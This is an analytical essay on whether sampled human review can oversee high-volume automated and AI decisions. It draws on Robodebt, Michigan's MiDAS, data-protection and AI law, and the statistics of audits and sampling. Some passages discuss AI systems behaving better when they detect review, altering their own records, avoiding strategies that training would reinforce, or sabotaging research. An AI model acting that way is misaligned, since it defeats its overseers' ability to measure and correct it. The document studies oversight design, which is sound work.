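In the discussion below the proposal, one critic objected that Bob could just as easily pick a test that flags harmless answers, which would teach an otherwise well-behaved agent to behave badly about half the time. The reply was that most of Bob's tests would have nothing to do with harm, and that in a low-stakes setting it is enough to stop bad choices from consistently serving one aim. The critic preferred to penalise the system for departing from what a careful human would do next, but that requires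 human examples and may limit the system to human ability. The proposal includes no experiments, so nobody yet knows whether the game would work on a real model.

### Errors that review never catches

Continued training doesn't remove mistakes that the judges approve of. In Buhl and colleagues' bound on the total loss, O(ρk√N + ρε′N), these mistakes make up the second term, which grows in proportion to the volume of decisions, N.

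The first term, which covers mistakes the system makes while it is still learning, may be the larger one early on. Ignoring constants, the two terms are equal at 100 million decisions if latency is 10,000 decisions, ε′ is 1% and the first term takes its tighter form from online learning theory. At ten billion decisions, learning accounts for 0.1% of the worst possible loss and uncaught errors still account for 1%. Faster retraining does not reduce ε′, and neither would more reviews by the same judges if they always err in the same direction. Buhl and colleagues expect random slips in judgement to average out over training, so they worry about systematic errors.

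A loss that grows with volume can still be acceptable, because the benefits usually grow with volume too. If an automated decision saves an insurer $1 in staff time, and 1% of decisions contain an uncaught mistake that costs $10, the mistakes cost ten cents per decision and the insurer still gains 90 cents, whatever the volume. Buhl and colleagues also think it plausible that people miss serious errors less often than trivial ones, which would make the real loss much smaller than the bound. Neither point helps much when errors combine, as they would in research sabotage or in Christiano's slowly deteriorating world, because the danger then comes from their total effect, which builds up faster at higher volume.

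Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques". They do not know how to confirm that an agent has tried its best strategies in training, rather than avoiding some that training would have reinforced. They also expect getting reliable human judgements to be one of the hardest parts. They still see a use for the approach with early, carefully isolated systems, which could do research that helps make later systems safe.

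A year later, three of the four returned to the subject in a more pessimistic paper. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety research done by AI could be badly misleading even if no AI system intends harm. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. Later work exposes the remaining mistakes in most fields, but in AI safety, developers might release a dangerous system because of a wrong safety assessment and find out too late.

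Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by an AI agent, each offering evidence that the next model is safe. Suppose each paper has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if all ten rest on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is one in ten. A reviewer could check every paper carefully and still miss this risk, because it comes from what the papers have in common.

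## Decisions that are minor for the operator and serious for the person

A benefits agency that makes a million decisions and gets 0.1% of them wrong has a good error rate, but it has wronged 1,000 people. If it audits 1,000 decisions at random, it will find about one of them. The other 999 gain nothing unless the agency uses what it found to look for similar cases and correct them.

By Christiano's definition of low stakes, a wrongly refused payment of a few hundred dollars matters very little, even if the person who needed it then can't pay the rent. Such cases are a problem for the premise that only average behaviour matters. Operators who review a sample can promise a low error rate, but that doesn't help someone whose own case is wrong, and a right to human review belongs to each person separately.

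### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2020, Australia's Robodebt scheme reclaimed welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. A royal commission, the country's most powerful form of public inquiry, investigated the scheme. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the overview from the commission's report.

Before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services compared the income recipients declared with the income employers reported to the tax office. Each year staff reviewed about 20,000 of the mismatches, choosing the largest and those most likely to involve an overpayment. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to provide detailed pay records. But officials had counted 866,857 possible overpayments in three financial years, which would have taken 43 years to review at that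 pace.

Robodebt removed the officer's investigation. Recipients got a letter telling them to explain the mismatch online. If they didn't reply, couldn't explain it or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the system spread the income evenly over the period the employer had reported, often a whole year, and calculated a debt from the result. The department also added a 10% penalty to debts.

The calculation was unreliable for anyone whose income varied. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing and claims benefits for the other half. Averaging gives her an income of A$500 in every fortnight, so she seems to have hidden A$500 a fortnight while on benefits, although everything she declared was true. The law based her entitlement on what she earned in each fortnight.

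Officials had evidence of this before the scheme began. In the department's own 2014 analysis, just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Government lawyers warned the same year that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In 2015 pilots, about 60% of recipients did not respond, so officials could expect the system to use averaging for most people.

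In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 letters a week. Staff had previously reviewed that many files in a year. The department left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. It also asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging.

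Terry Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, puts the Robodebt total at 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people. An earlier Senate committee report, *Accountability and justice*, estimated the number of people at about 433,000. The government refunded or cancelled A$1.751 billion, or about A$2,200 a debt. A government department can easily absorb a A$2,200 error, but some of the families who received these demands were already struggling financially. The royal commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who were caught up in the scheme and died by suicide.

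The scheme was also costly for the government because so many of the debts shared the same flaw. Officials had budgeted for A$4.8 billion in savings, but the Attorney-General's Department's summary gives estimated savings of A$406 million and costs of A$971 million.

### Why correction took three years

The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, more than three years after the full launch. Nearly all the averaged debts in the 2014 analysis had differed from the manual calculation, so a small random audit would have exposed the problem in days. But the department already had that analysis, and it had many complaints by the end of 2016.

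Part of the trouble was that people measured error with figures that didn't show how many of the debts were wrong. The department reported that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called the remaining 20% an error rate.

Outside scrutiny also failed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, examined the scheme in 2017, but officials at first withheld the 2014 legal advice and then gave a false explanation of it. Ministers later cited the ombudsman's report as proof that the scheme was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one of them by intentionally misleading the ombudsman. It cleared four other people.

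People who challenged their debts at a tribunal often won. In *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (2024), the judge Emilios Kyrou counts 431 tribunal decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned averaging as evidence of a debt, and about 114 that accepted it. Carney, then a tribunal member, ruled in March 2017 that the method was unlawful. The department didn't appeal, but it treated such rulings as binding only in the individual case and went on using averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other recipients had no way to learn of them.

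In 2019 a recipient took her case to the Federal Court. Government lawyers advised that averaging could not establish her debt, and the department recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling on the method. Averaging stopped only after a second court challenge and advice from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers. The royal commission concluded that individual review "could make no impression" on such a large systemic failure.

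In Robodebt, the premise that review corrects the system in time therefore also failed. How long a correction takes depends on managers as well as reviewers. The reviewers had found the fault by March 2017, but the system kept making the same mistake for another 32 months.

### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan used a system called MiDAS to decide who qualified for unemployment benefits and who had committed fraud. Bridge Michigan, a news outlet, reports that the system was designed to operate without human oversight. Between late 2013 and mid-2015, MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state re-examined some of them and found 93% were wrong.

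The state then began reviewing about 28,000 other cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that it had reversed 47.5% of the cases it had reviewed that year. The reversal rates for the two groups differed so much that an operator who had looked at only one group would have badly misjudged the other.

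Some of those wrongly accused faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars (FOX 17, *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings*, 2016). They had a right to appeal, but the state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not notified people properly, so they could not appeal in time (Open Minds, *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud*, 2017).

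The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency promised in autumn 2015 that employees would double-check the system's findings. It finished reviewing the old cases in August 2017, nearly four years after the false accusations began, and was then refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

### What the law requires now

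Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, unless they are necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises them. If the operator relies on a contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. If a law authorises the automation, as it might for a benefits agency, that law must include suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't require human review to be one of them.

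An operator that qualifies for none of these exceptions needs a person to take a real part in every such decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the general prohibition on solely automated significant decisions with a duty to provide safeguards. Operators can automate these decisions on most lawful grounds, as long as they inform people and let them give their views, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so the operator still has these duties if an official just clicks "approve".

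Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, overriding their outputs and stopping them. The article generally doesn't set how many decisions people must review. The main exception is when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face. At least two people must then separately confirm the match before the operator acts on it, although the law can exempt some police, migration and border uses.

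Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and public benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, the Act might not cover a system like Robodebt, because its definition of AI is not meant to include software that only carries out rules written by people. The GDPR does not exclude such software.

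| Rule | What it demands | Number of reviews as volume grows |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, where no exception applies | Human involvement in every significant decision | Equals the volume of those decisions |
| GDPR Article 22, where the basis is a contract or consent | Review on request | Grows with the number of requests |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Review on request | Grows with the number of requests |
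| AI Act Article 14, from December 2027 | The ability to intervene, plus confirmation of most remote biometric matches | No set number, except for biometric matches |

Only the requirement that people be able to intervene is clearly compatible with costs that grow more slowly than the number of decisions. An operator might still comply if the same small team oversaw ten times as many decisions, as long as the operator could show that the oversight remained effective. But this requirement doesn't give individuals a right to have anyone look at their case.

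### The cost of review on request

If 1% of people appeal, the cost of handling appeals grows in proportion to the number of decisions, as it does when an operator audits a fixed share of them. Appeals are also likely to take longer than audits, because the reviewer has to consider new evidence and explain the result. If a system makes a million decisions a day and each appeal takes an hour, the 10,000 daily appeals would occupy 1,250 people working eight-hour shifts.

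The cost of handling appeals falls more slowly than the error rate, because people also appeal against correct decisions. Suppose 1% of a million decisions are wrong, and 20% of the people wronged appeal, as do 0.8% of everyone else. That makes 2,000 justified appeals and 7,920 unjustified ones, a total of 9,920, or about 1% of all decisions. If the operator cuts the error rate to 0.1%, justified appeals fall to 200, but the total falls only to 8,192.

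Review on request can be affordable, even though its cost per decision does not fall towards zero as volume grows. If 1% of people appeal and each appeal costs $50, review adds an average of 50 cents per decision. An agency that saves $5 per decision through automation can easily pay that.

Review on request also focuses reviewers' time on likely mistakes. In the example with a 1% error rate, reviewers find an error in about 20% of appeals, compared with 1% of randomly chosen decisions. The people affected choose which cases get reviewed, and they often know facts that the system lacks, such as when a job ended. But 8,000 of the 10,000 people wronged do not appeal, and reviewers can't tell from the appeals how many such people there are.

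Robodebt shows how large that silent group can be. Kyrou's counts of tribunal decisions for and against averaging add up to about 545, or fewer than one for every 1,000 debts, although other people contested their debts within the department or on other grounds. Some recipients had moved house and never saw the letter. Others no longer had payslips, and their former employer had closed or wouldn't help. Some were too embarrassed to tell an employer that they had been on benefits. Even those who wanted to appeal struggled to work out what had gone wrong, because the debt notices did not explain the calculation.

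Community Legal Centres Australia says in *Vision for Justice* that Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people and people in regional and remote communities have historically had low rates of appeal to the federal tribunal. It adds that applying is especially difficult for people who live in poverty, experience domestic violence, have a disability, speak limited English or lack a lawyer. Many of these people have little to fall back on if a payment stops, so those hurt most by a wrong decision may be the least likely to contest it.

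An operator also has a financial reason to keep appeals rare. Clear notices and a staffed telephone line help people find mistakes, but they create more work for the operator. A low appeal rate can therefore mean that decisions are good or that appealing is hard. An operator could find out which by auditing a random sample of uncontested decisions.

### Whether a human reviewer is a real safeguard

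Rules that require human involvement may do harm if the people involved can't do the job. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveys 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they call for. In his view, the policies then legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can point to the human reviewer as proof of safety, and both the agency and the software vendor can avoid responsibility for the harm. Some reviewers approve outputs out of habit, and others have no time to do anything else. Green says human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Hindi, 2025, *Green*).

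Robodebt offers some support for this view. In early 2017, after the public outcry, the minister had staff carry out a manual step before the system calculated a debt by averaging. Over the next three financial years, 52% to 66% of debts still involved averaging. The manual step could not make those debts lawful while the department still accepted averaging as proof.

A right to review can be just as ineffective. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) describes Australian welfare programmes in which even a tribunal can only order a new assessment by the same automated system. Such a review could cost an operator very little, but it would repeat any mistake built into the system.

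Defenders of human oversight can point to Robodebt, where the royal commission called the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm. Before Robodebt, compliance officers had time, access to employers' records and the power to drop a case. The tribunal members who later rejected averaging could overturn the department's decisions. Both groups could provide real oversight, which suggests that Green's objection applies mainly to human review without the necessary time, information or authority. The legal scholars Benedict Sheehy and Yee-Fui Ng, whose work Carney cites, favour human oversight of adverse decisions. An agency would then not have to review the payments it approves, but the cost of review would still grow with the number of refusals.

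The Australian politician Bill Shorten used a similar defence when critics compared automated assessments for disability support to Robodebt. According to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, he replied that they kept a human in the loop and that staff could modify people's plans by hand. Green's argument implies that this should reassure people only if there is evidence that staff do find and correct mistakes.

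Green would require agencies to provide such evidence before they adopt an algorithm. They would have to justify using it at all, show that the planned human oversight works, and get public approval. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended giving individuals a clear path to review, having a public body audit automated decisions, and publishing the rules the systems apply. These proposals are compatible, and an auditor could test whether individual review works by checking how often reviewers change a decision and whether the agency then corrects similar cases.

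Australia has since tried to make individual appeals lead to wider corrections. Under the reforms that Kyrou describes, the new federal tribunal must publish decisions with significant legal or policy implications, and its president must report systemic problems to ministers. Kyrou thinks that under these rules the tribunal would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017. But Carney argues that the reforms have restored adequate ways for individuals to get mistakes corrected while neglecting measures to prevent or respond to systemic harm.

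## How many reviews it takes to measure an error rate

The argument's second premise is that a sample of fixed size can measure average behaviour, however many decisions the system makes. This is true of an error rate but not of the total number of errors. Measuring an error rate is like polling a country, which takes about as many interviews whether the country is large or small.

### The sample size for a rate

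A reviewer picks m decisions at random and marks each one right or wrong. If a share p of all decisions is wrong, the share of errors in such samples averages p, with a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/m). About 95% of samples come within two standard deviations of the true rate, so the margin of error, e, is 2√(p(1−p)/m). Solving for m gives:

**m = 4p(1−p)/e²**

Measuring a 5% error rate to within one percentage point therefore takes 4 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01², or 1,900, reviews. The volume N does not appear in the formula. It matters slightly when the sample is a large share of all decisions, so about 1,600 reviews are enough for 10,000 decisions, but a million decisions need 1,896 and a billion need 1,900. At two minutes per review, that is about 63 hours of reading for either a million or a billion decisions.

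Halving the margin of error quadruples the number of reviews needed. Rare errors also need larger samples, because a margin of one percentage point is too wide to be useful when the error rate is 0.1%. Measuring that rate to within half its size takes about 16,000 reviews, in which reviewers would find about 16 errors. Those 16,000 reviews would be enough whether there are a million decisions or a billion.

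CMS, the agency that runs the US public health insurance programme Medicare, estimates payment errors by reviewing a sample of claims. It has typically reviewed about 37,500 claims a year, and reviewed 50,000 for its 2024 figure. In 2025, an estimated 6.55% of the money, or $28.83 billion, was paid improperly, according to HHS, the health department. That implies total payments of about $440 billion.

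Until 2002 the sample had about 6,000 claims. It gave a national rate, but CMS says it was too small to give one for each contractor or type of provider. If 50 contractors had handled equal shares, each would have had 120 claims in the sample, and a rate of 6.55% would have had a margin of about 4.5 points. Every group an operator wants to measure separately needs its own sample. Measuring a 5% error rate to within one point in each of 20 languages takes 38,000 reviews in total. A new version of the system also needs a fresh sample, because the old one measured different behaviour. The number of reviews can therefore grow with volume if the extra volume brings new kinds of work or more frequent updates.

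The margin of error also depends on how reviewers pick the decisions. Reading whole sessions is quicker because the reviewer learns the context only once per session, but 19 sessions of 100 decisions provide less information than 1,900 decisions picked at random. If the correlation between errors in the same session is 0.1, the variance is 10.9 times as large and the margin grows from one percentage point to 3.3. Random sampling across sessions measures the rate correctly even when errors cluster.

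### When reviewers find no errors

A clean sample does not show that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that m random reviews find no error is (1−p)^m. At 95% confidence, an operator can rule out any rate that would make a clean sample less than 5% likely. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1−p is about −p, so the limit is where pm equals 3:

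**p is below about 3/m**

If 1,000 reviews find no errors, the error rate is probably below 0.3%, which could still mean up to 3,000 errors in a million decisions. For a sample of m reviews, the limit rises to about 4.7/m if the sample contains one error and 6.3/m if it contains two, or 0.47% and 0.63% for 1,000 reviews.

By the same reasoning, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − (1−p)^m. Bodkin and colleagues use this formula to plan the comprehension audits they propose for AI companies. In these audits, independent auditors choose a piece of research or code and question the people responsible for it, who must explain it without help from AI. If they can't, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work until they can. The auditors prepare without telling the staff, then question them too soon for anyone to learn what they didn't already understand.

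A single piece of work may involve hundreds of runs by AI agents, so one audit covers far more than one decision. But the audit tests whether staff understand the work, and they could understand work that still contains errors.

If staff would fail a quarter of all audits, 17 random audits have a 99% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁷) of including at least one failure. The table gives Bodkin and colleagues' figures for three failure rates, and the bottom row applies the same formula to a failure rate of 1%.

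| Share of audits that staff would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |

A company that runs 17 audits a quarter has only a 16% chance of finding a failure if the failure rate is 1%. For low failure rates, Bodkin and colleagues recommend auditing work that shows warning signs, such as little human review. They would still choose some audits at random, because only those can show whether understanding is getting better or worse. Finding one failure in 17 random audits is a reason to look more closely, but it is a poor estimate of the failure rate because it is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 0.15% and 29%.

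### A tolerated rate and a tolerated total

An operator who can accept one error per thousand decisions needs 3,000 clean reviews at any volume. But some operators can accept only a certain number of errors in total, H, however many decisions their system makes. The tolerated rate is then H/N, which falls as volume grows. By the rule for clean samples, the number of reviews needed is:

**m ≈ 3N/H**

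The table compares the two standards. At a million decisions a day they are identical.

| Decisions a day | Clean reviews to show an error rate below 0.1% | Errors a day that this allows | Clean reviews to show fewer than 1,000 errors a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10 million | 3,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 100 million | 3,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 billion | 3,000 | 1 million | 3 million |

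With a fixed total of H errors, the review rate is about 3/H at every volume, so the cost of review grows in proportion to the number of decisions. The rate is also very high when the total is small. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, reviewers must read about 26% of all decisions if there are ten errors and 95% if there is only one.

The second premise therefore holds only if the operator can tolerate more errors as volume grows. An insurer often can, if its savings also grow with volume. A fixed limit on total errors is the right standard when a certain number of errors is enough to cause a disaster, as when enough bad actions could sabotage research in a sealed datacentre. At high volume, ruling out such a disaster by sampling takes many reviews, even if the error rate is tiny.

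Other standards fall between these two. Under Christiano's bound, the total loss can grow with the square root of volume. If an operator applies the same rule to errors, tolerating 1,000 in a million decisions and 10,000 in a hundred million, the reviews needed rise from 3,000 to 30,000, so the cost per decision still falls. These figures cover only measurement, and training a system on reviewers' verdicts may take more reviews.

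### Getting more from each review

An operator can review fewer decisions by dividing them into groups with different error rates, a method called stratified sampling. If 90% of decisions are routine, with a 2% error rate, and the other 10% are complicated, with a 32% error rate, the overall rate is 5%. Measuring that rate to within one percentage point takes 1,900 reviews with a simple random sample. It takes about 1,580 if the operator samples each group in proportion to its size and combines the results, because chance no longer affects how many complicated cases the sample contains.

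The statistician Jerzy Neyman published a rule in 1934 that reduces the number of reviews needed. It allocates reviews in proportion to each group's size times its standard deviation, √(p(1−p)). In this example, 27% of the reviews go to the complicated tenth of decisions, and the total falls to about 1,190.

AI predictions can reduce the number further. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a few human labels with many predictions, building on older methods from survey statistics. In an audit, an AI checker would judge every decision and people would review a random sample. The estimate is then:

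**error rate = share the checker flags overall − (share it flags in the sample − share reviewers find wrong in the sample)**

Suppose the checker flags 7.0% of a million decisions. Reviewers read 1,000 at random and find 50 errors, or 5.0%. The checker flagged 72 of the same 1,000, or 7.2%, including 46 of the 50 errors and 26 sound decisions. It therefore overstated the sample's error rate by 2.2 percentage points. Subtracting 2.2 from 7.0 gives a corrected estimate of 4.8% for all million decisions. The margin of error is about 1.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the 1,000 reviews alone. Without the checker, reviewers would have to read about 1,600 decisions to get the same margin.

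Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on seven scientific problems. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 human labels instead of 449. They compared label counts for six of the problems, and the method needed 15% to 60% fewer labels. When they relied on the AI predictions alone, the confidence interval missed the true value every time.

If the checker and the reviewers often disagree, this correction can be less precise than the reviews alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) describes a version that weights the checker's predictions by how useful they prove to be, with a weight of zero if they are useless. In the example above, the best weight is about 0.63, and the 1,000 reviews then give an estimate as precise as about 2,300 reviews would without the checker.

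That example assumes an unusually good checker, which is correct on about 97% of decisions when the system is correct on about 95%. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the checker is no more accurate than the system it judges, no method of this kind can save more than half the human labels. In the paper's experiments, larger savings appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones. An operator who already uses the best available model to make the decisions may have no more accurate checker, unless checking a decision is easier than making it.

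Dorner and colleagues also show why a checker that usually agrees with reviewers may still be unsafe to use alone. If the checker agrees with them on 97% of decisions and the true error rate is 5%, its estimate could still be anywhere from 2% to 8%.

*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several AI predictors with different prices. The method chooses which predictors to use for each case and assigns more human labels to the cases where the predictions leave the most uncertainty. Such methods make each review more informative, but they do not change how the number of reviews needed grows with volume. If the operator can tolerate only a fixed total of errors, doubling the volume offsets the savings from a method that halves the number of reviews.

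### Learning where reviews help most

To follow Neyman's rule, an operator has to know how much each group's results vary, which is usually unclear before the reviews begin. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) proposes a way to learn this during the review. It defines a task's difficulty as the variation in human answers that remains after making the best use of the AI's predictions. If tasks are equally important and cost the same to label, each should get labels in proportion to the square root of its difficulty, so a task that is four times as difficult gets twice as many.

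The method starts with three labels for each task. It then repeatedly estimates where one more label would reduce the error most for its cost, and assigns the next label there. Tasks with few labels get a bonus so that misleading early labels do not permanently exclude them.

Ye and colleagues first tested this on 100 simulated survey questions for which the AI's accuracy varied widely. The method needed 18% to 23% fewer human labels to match the accuracy of an even split that also used the AI predictions. They then took 68 multiple-choice questions from a real survey of more than 2,000 people and had GPT-4.1-mini predict each person's answers from their profile. Here the method needed at most 4.5% fewer labels than an even split with AI predictions, and 6.9% fewer than an even split without them.

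The saving was smaller partly because the real questions differed less in difficulty. Splitting 2,000 labels evenly gave an expected error only about 10% above that of the best possible allocation, compared with 36% in the simulation. The AI also predicted the same answer for everyone on 21 of the 68 questions, so its predictions could not help with those.

With fewer than about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question, splitting the labels evenly across questions was more accurate. The other method did worse mainly because of questions with two possible answers. If the early answers happened to agree, it rated the question as easy and assigned it few further labels, even though the estimate was still poor.

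Ye and colleagues suggest using their method to audit AI outputs, but this weakness could be worse there. At a 1% error rate, the first three reviews of a task find no error 97% of the time, and the first 24 find none 79% of the time, so almost every type of decision would look easy at first. An operator would need to review a substantial minimum sample of each type before using the method to reassign reviewers.

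### Returning to full inspection

An operator can also vary the review rate according to what reviewers find. The statistician Harold Dodge published a plan for this in 1943, which *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes as a method for goods coming off a production belt. It works as follows:

1. Inspect every item until i items in a row are good.
2. From then on, inspect only a random fraction f of the items.
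3. As soon as an inspected item is bad, go back to inspecting every item.

Inspectors replace each bad item they find with a good one. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, gives the share of items they inspect in the long run:

**share inspected = f / (f + (1−f)(1−p)^i)**

With f = 1% and i = 100, a system that gets 5% of its decisions wrong rarely makes 100 good decisions in a row, so each period of full inspection lasts about 3,360 decisions on average. Sampling then lasts about 2,000 decisions until reviewers find an error, and they read 20 of those. Altogether they read about 3,380 of every 5,360 decisions, or 63%, as the formula predicts.

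| Error rate before review | Share reviewed | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 0.97% |
| 3.5% | 26% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 63% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 0.03% |

With these settings, the remaining error rate never exceeds about 2.6% in the long run, because reviewers catch most errors when there are many. Review becomes expensive only when the system works poorly.

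The plan is harder to apply to a high-volume AI system. At a million decisions a day and two minutes a review, it requires about 370 hours of review a day when the error rate is 0.1%. If a fault raises the rate to 5%, it requires about 21,000 hours, or more than 2,600 people working eight-hour shifts. Few operators could find that many reviewers at short notice, so most would have to slow the system down, stop it or restore an earlier version. They could still use the finding that triggers full inspection as an alarm.

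With fixed settings, the number of reviews also grows in proportion to volume. Hryniewicz describes later plans that could reduce the cost by lowering the sampling rate in stages as the record of good work gets longer. But in each period of sampling, reviewers who check a fraction f of decisions let through an average of 1/f − 1 errors before they find one. That average is 99 errors if they check one decision in 100, and 9,999 if they check one in 10,000.

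Dodge's guarantee assumes statistical control, which Derman, Johns and Lieberman define in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* as a constant probability of error, with each item independent of the others. Lieberman proved in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* (1953) that without this assumption the plan still guarantees a limit, which is (1/f − 1)/(1/f + i). In the example, that limit is 49.5%, compared with 2.6% under statistical control.

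### What random sampling assumes

The 49.5% figure comes from a process that makes no errors during full inspection and only errors during sampling. Hryniewicz reports the common criticism that this is unrealistic, since only an all-knowing "evil demon" could outwit the inspector this way. A machine that stamps metal parts could not do it, but an AI system might if it could tell when people were checking everything, for instance because its actions had to wait for approval.

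Any sample gives a misleading result if the system behaves better on the decisions that people review. To prevent this, an operator can choose the sample at random after the system has acted. The system then cannot predict which decisions people will review, so it cannot behave better on those alone. It must also be unable to alter the records, because its own account of what it did may be false. The same precautions apply when people sample the decisions that a screening model has cleared.

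Every formula in this section also assumes that reviewers judge correctly. Suppose the true error rate is 0.1%, and reviewers catch 80% of errors but wrongly reject 2% of sound decisions. They will report an error rate of about 2.1%, roughly 20 times the true figure, and almost all the errors they report will be false alarms. More reviews would narrow the margin of error around 2.1% without bringing the estimate closer to 0.1%.

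If reviewers catch only 60% of errors, a clean sample of m reviews shows that the error rate is below 5/m, not the usual 3/m. Prediction-powered inference does not account for missed errors, because it corrects the AI's predictions to match the reviewers' verdicts. If all the reviewers miss the same kind of mistake, they could review every decision and still conclude that it never happens.

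## How many reviews it takes to correct the system, with and without irreversible harm

The argument's third premise is that operators can use what reviewers find to correct the system before it does much harm. The number of reviews this takes can be worked out with online learning theory, the mathematics behind Christiano's bound on losses in low-stakes settings. His bound assumes a verdict on every decision, but an operator who wants to keep review affordable can pay for only a few.

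### Learning from a verdict on every decision

Suppose an insurer has 1,024 candidate rules for deciding claims. One of them is always right, but nobody knows which. For each claim, the software follows the majority of the rules that have made no mistakes so far. A reviewer then gives the correct answer, and the software discards every rule that got the claim wrong. Each time the software is wrong, it discards at least half of the remaining rules, because the majority it followed was wrong. After the software's tenth mistake, only the rule that is always right can be left, because 1,024 halved ten times is one.

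*Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven, 2023) uses this method to introduce its subject. The software makes at most ten mistakes whether it handles a thousand claims or a billion.

Real problems rarely have a perfect rule. When none exists, the software can keep all the rules and give each a weight, which it lowers whenever the rule is wrong. For each decision it picks a rule at random, favouring those with more weight. With ten rules and a million decisions, this method (called Hedge) makes on average at most about 1,070 more mistakes than the best of the ten. If the best rule is wrong on 20% of decisions, the software is wrong on average on at most about 20.1%.

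Those 1,070 extra mistakes are the software's regret, which is how many more mistakes it makes than the best rule on its list. Regret grows only with the square root of the number of decisions, but software with low regret can still make many mistakes if every rule on the list is bad.

### Learning from a sample

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove that a learner can manage with verdicts on a random sample. Take any learning method whose regret is at most R(m) over m decisions when it gets a verdict on each one. Now let it make N decisions, of which people review about m at random, and let it learn from those alone. Its expected regret is then bounded as follows:

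**regret ≤ (N/m) × R(m)**

The m reviewed decisions form a complete run with full feedback, so the regret on them is at most R(m). Because they were picked at random, each one represents N/m decisions. If people review one decision in 100, the system makes about 100 mistakes for every one it can learn from. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz had proved a similar bound for one particular algorithm on the same problem in *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction* (2005).

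For many methods, R(m) is roughly √m. The bound then becomes N/√m, or an average of 1/√m per decision, where 1 is the largest possible loss from one decision. With 10,000 reviews, this average is about 0.01, whether the system makes a million decisions or a billion. The total grows in proportion to volume unless the operator adds reviews. If m = N^a, the total is of order N^(1−a/2). The table ignores constants.

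| Number of reviews | Reviews at 1 million decisions | Total loss | Reviews at 100 million decisions | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, whatever the volume | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Square root of volume (a = 1/2) | 1,000 | 32,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Volume to the power 2/3 (a = 2/3) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 215,000 | 215,000 |
| Every decision (a = 1) | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 100,000,000 | 10,000 |

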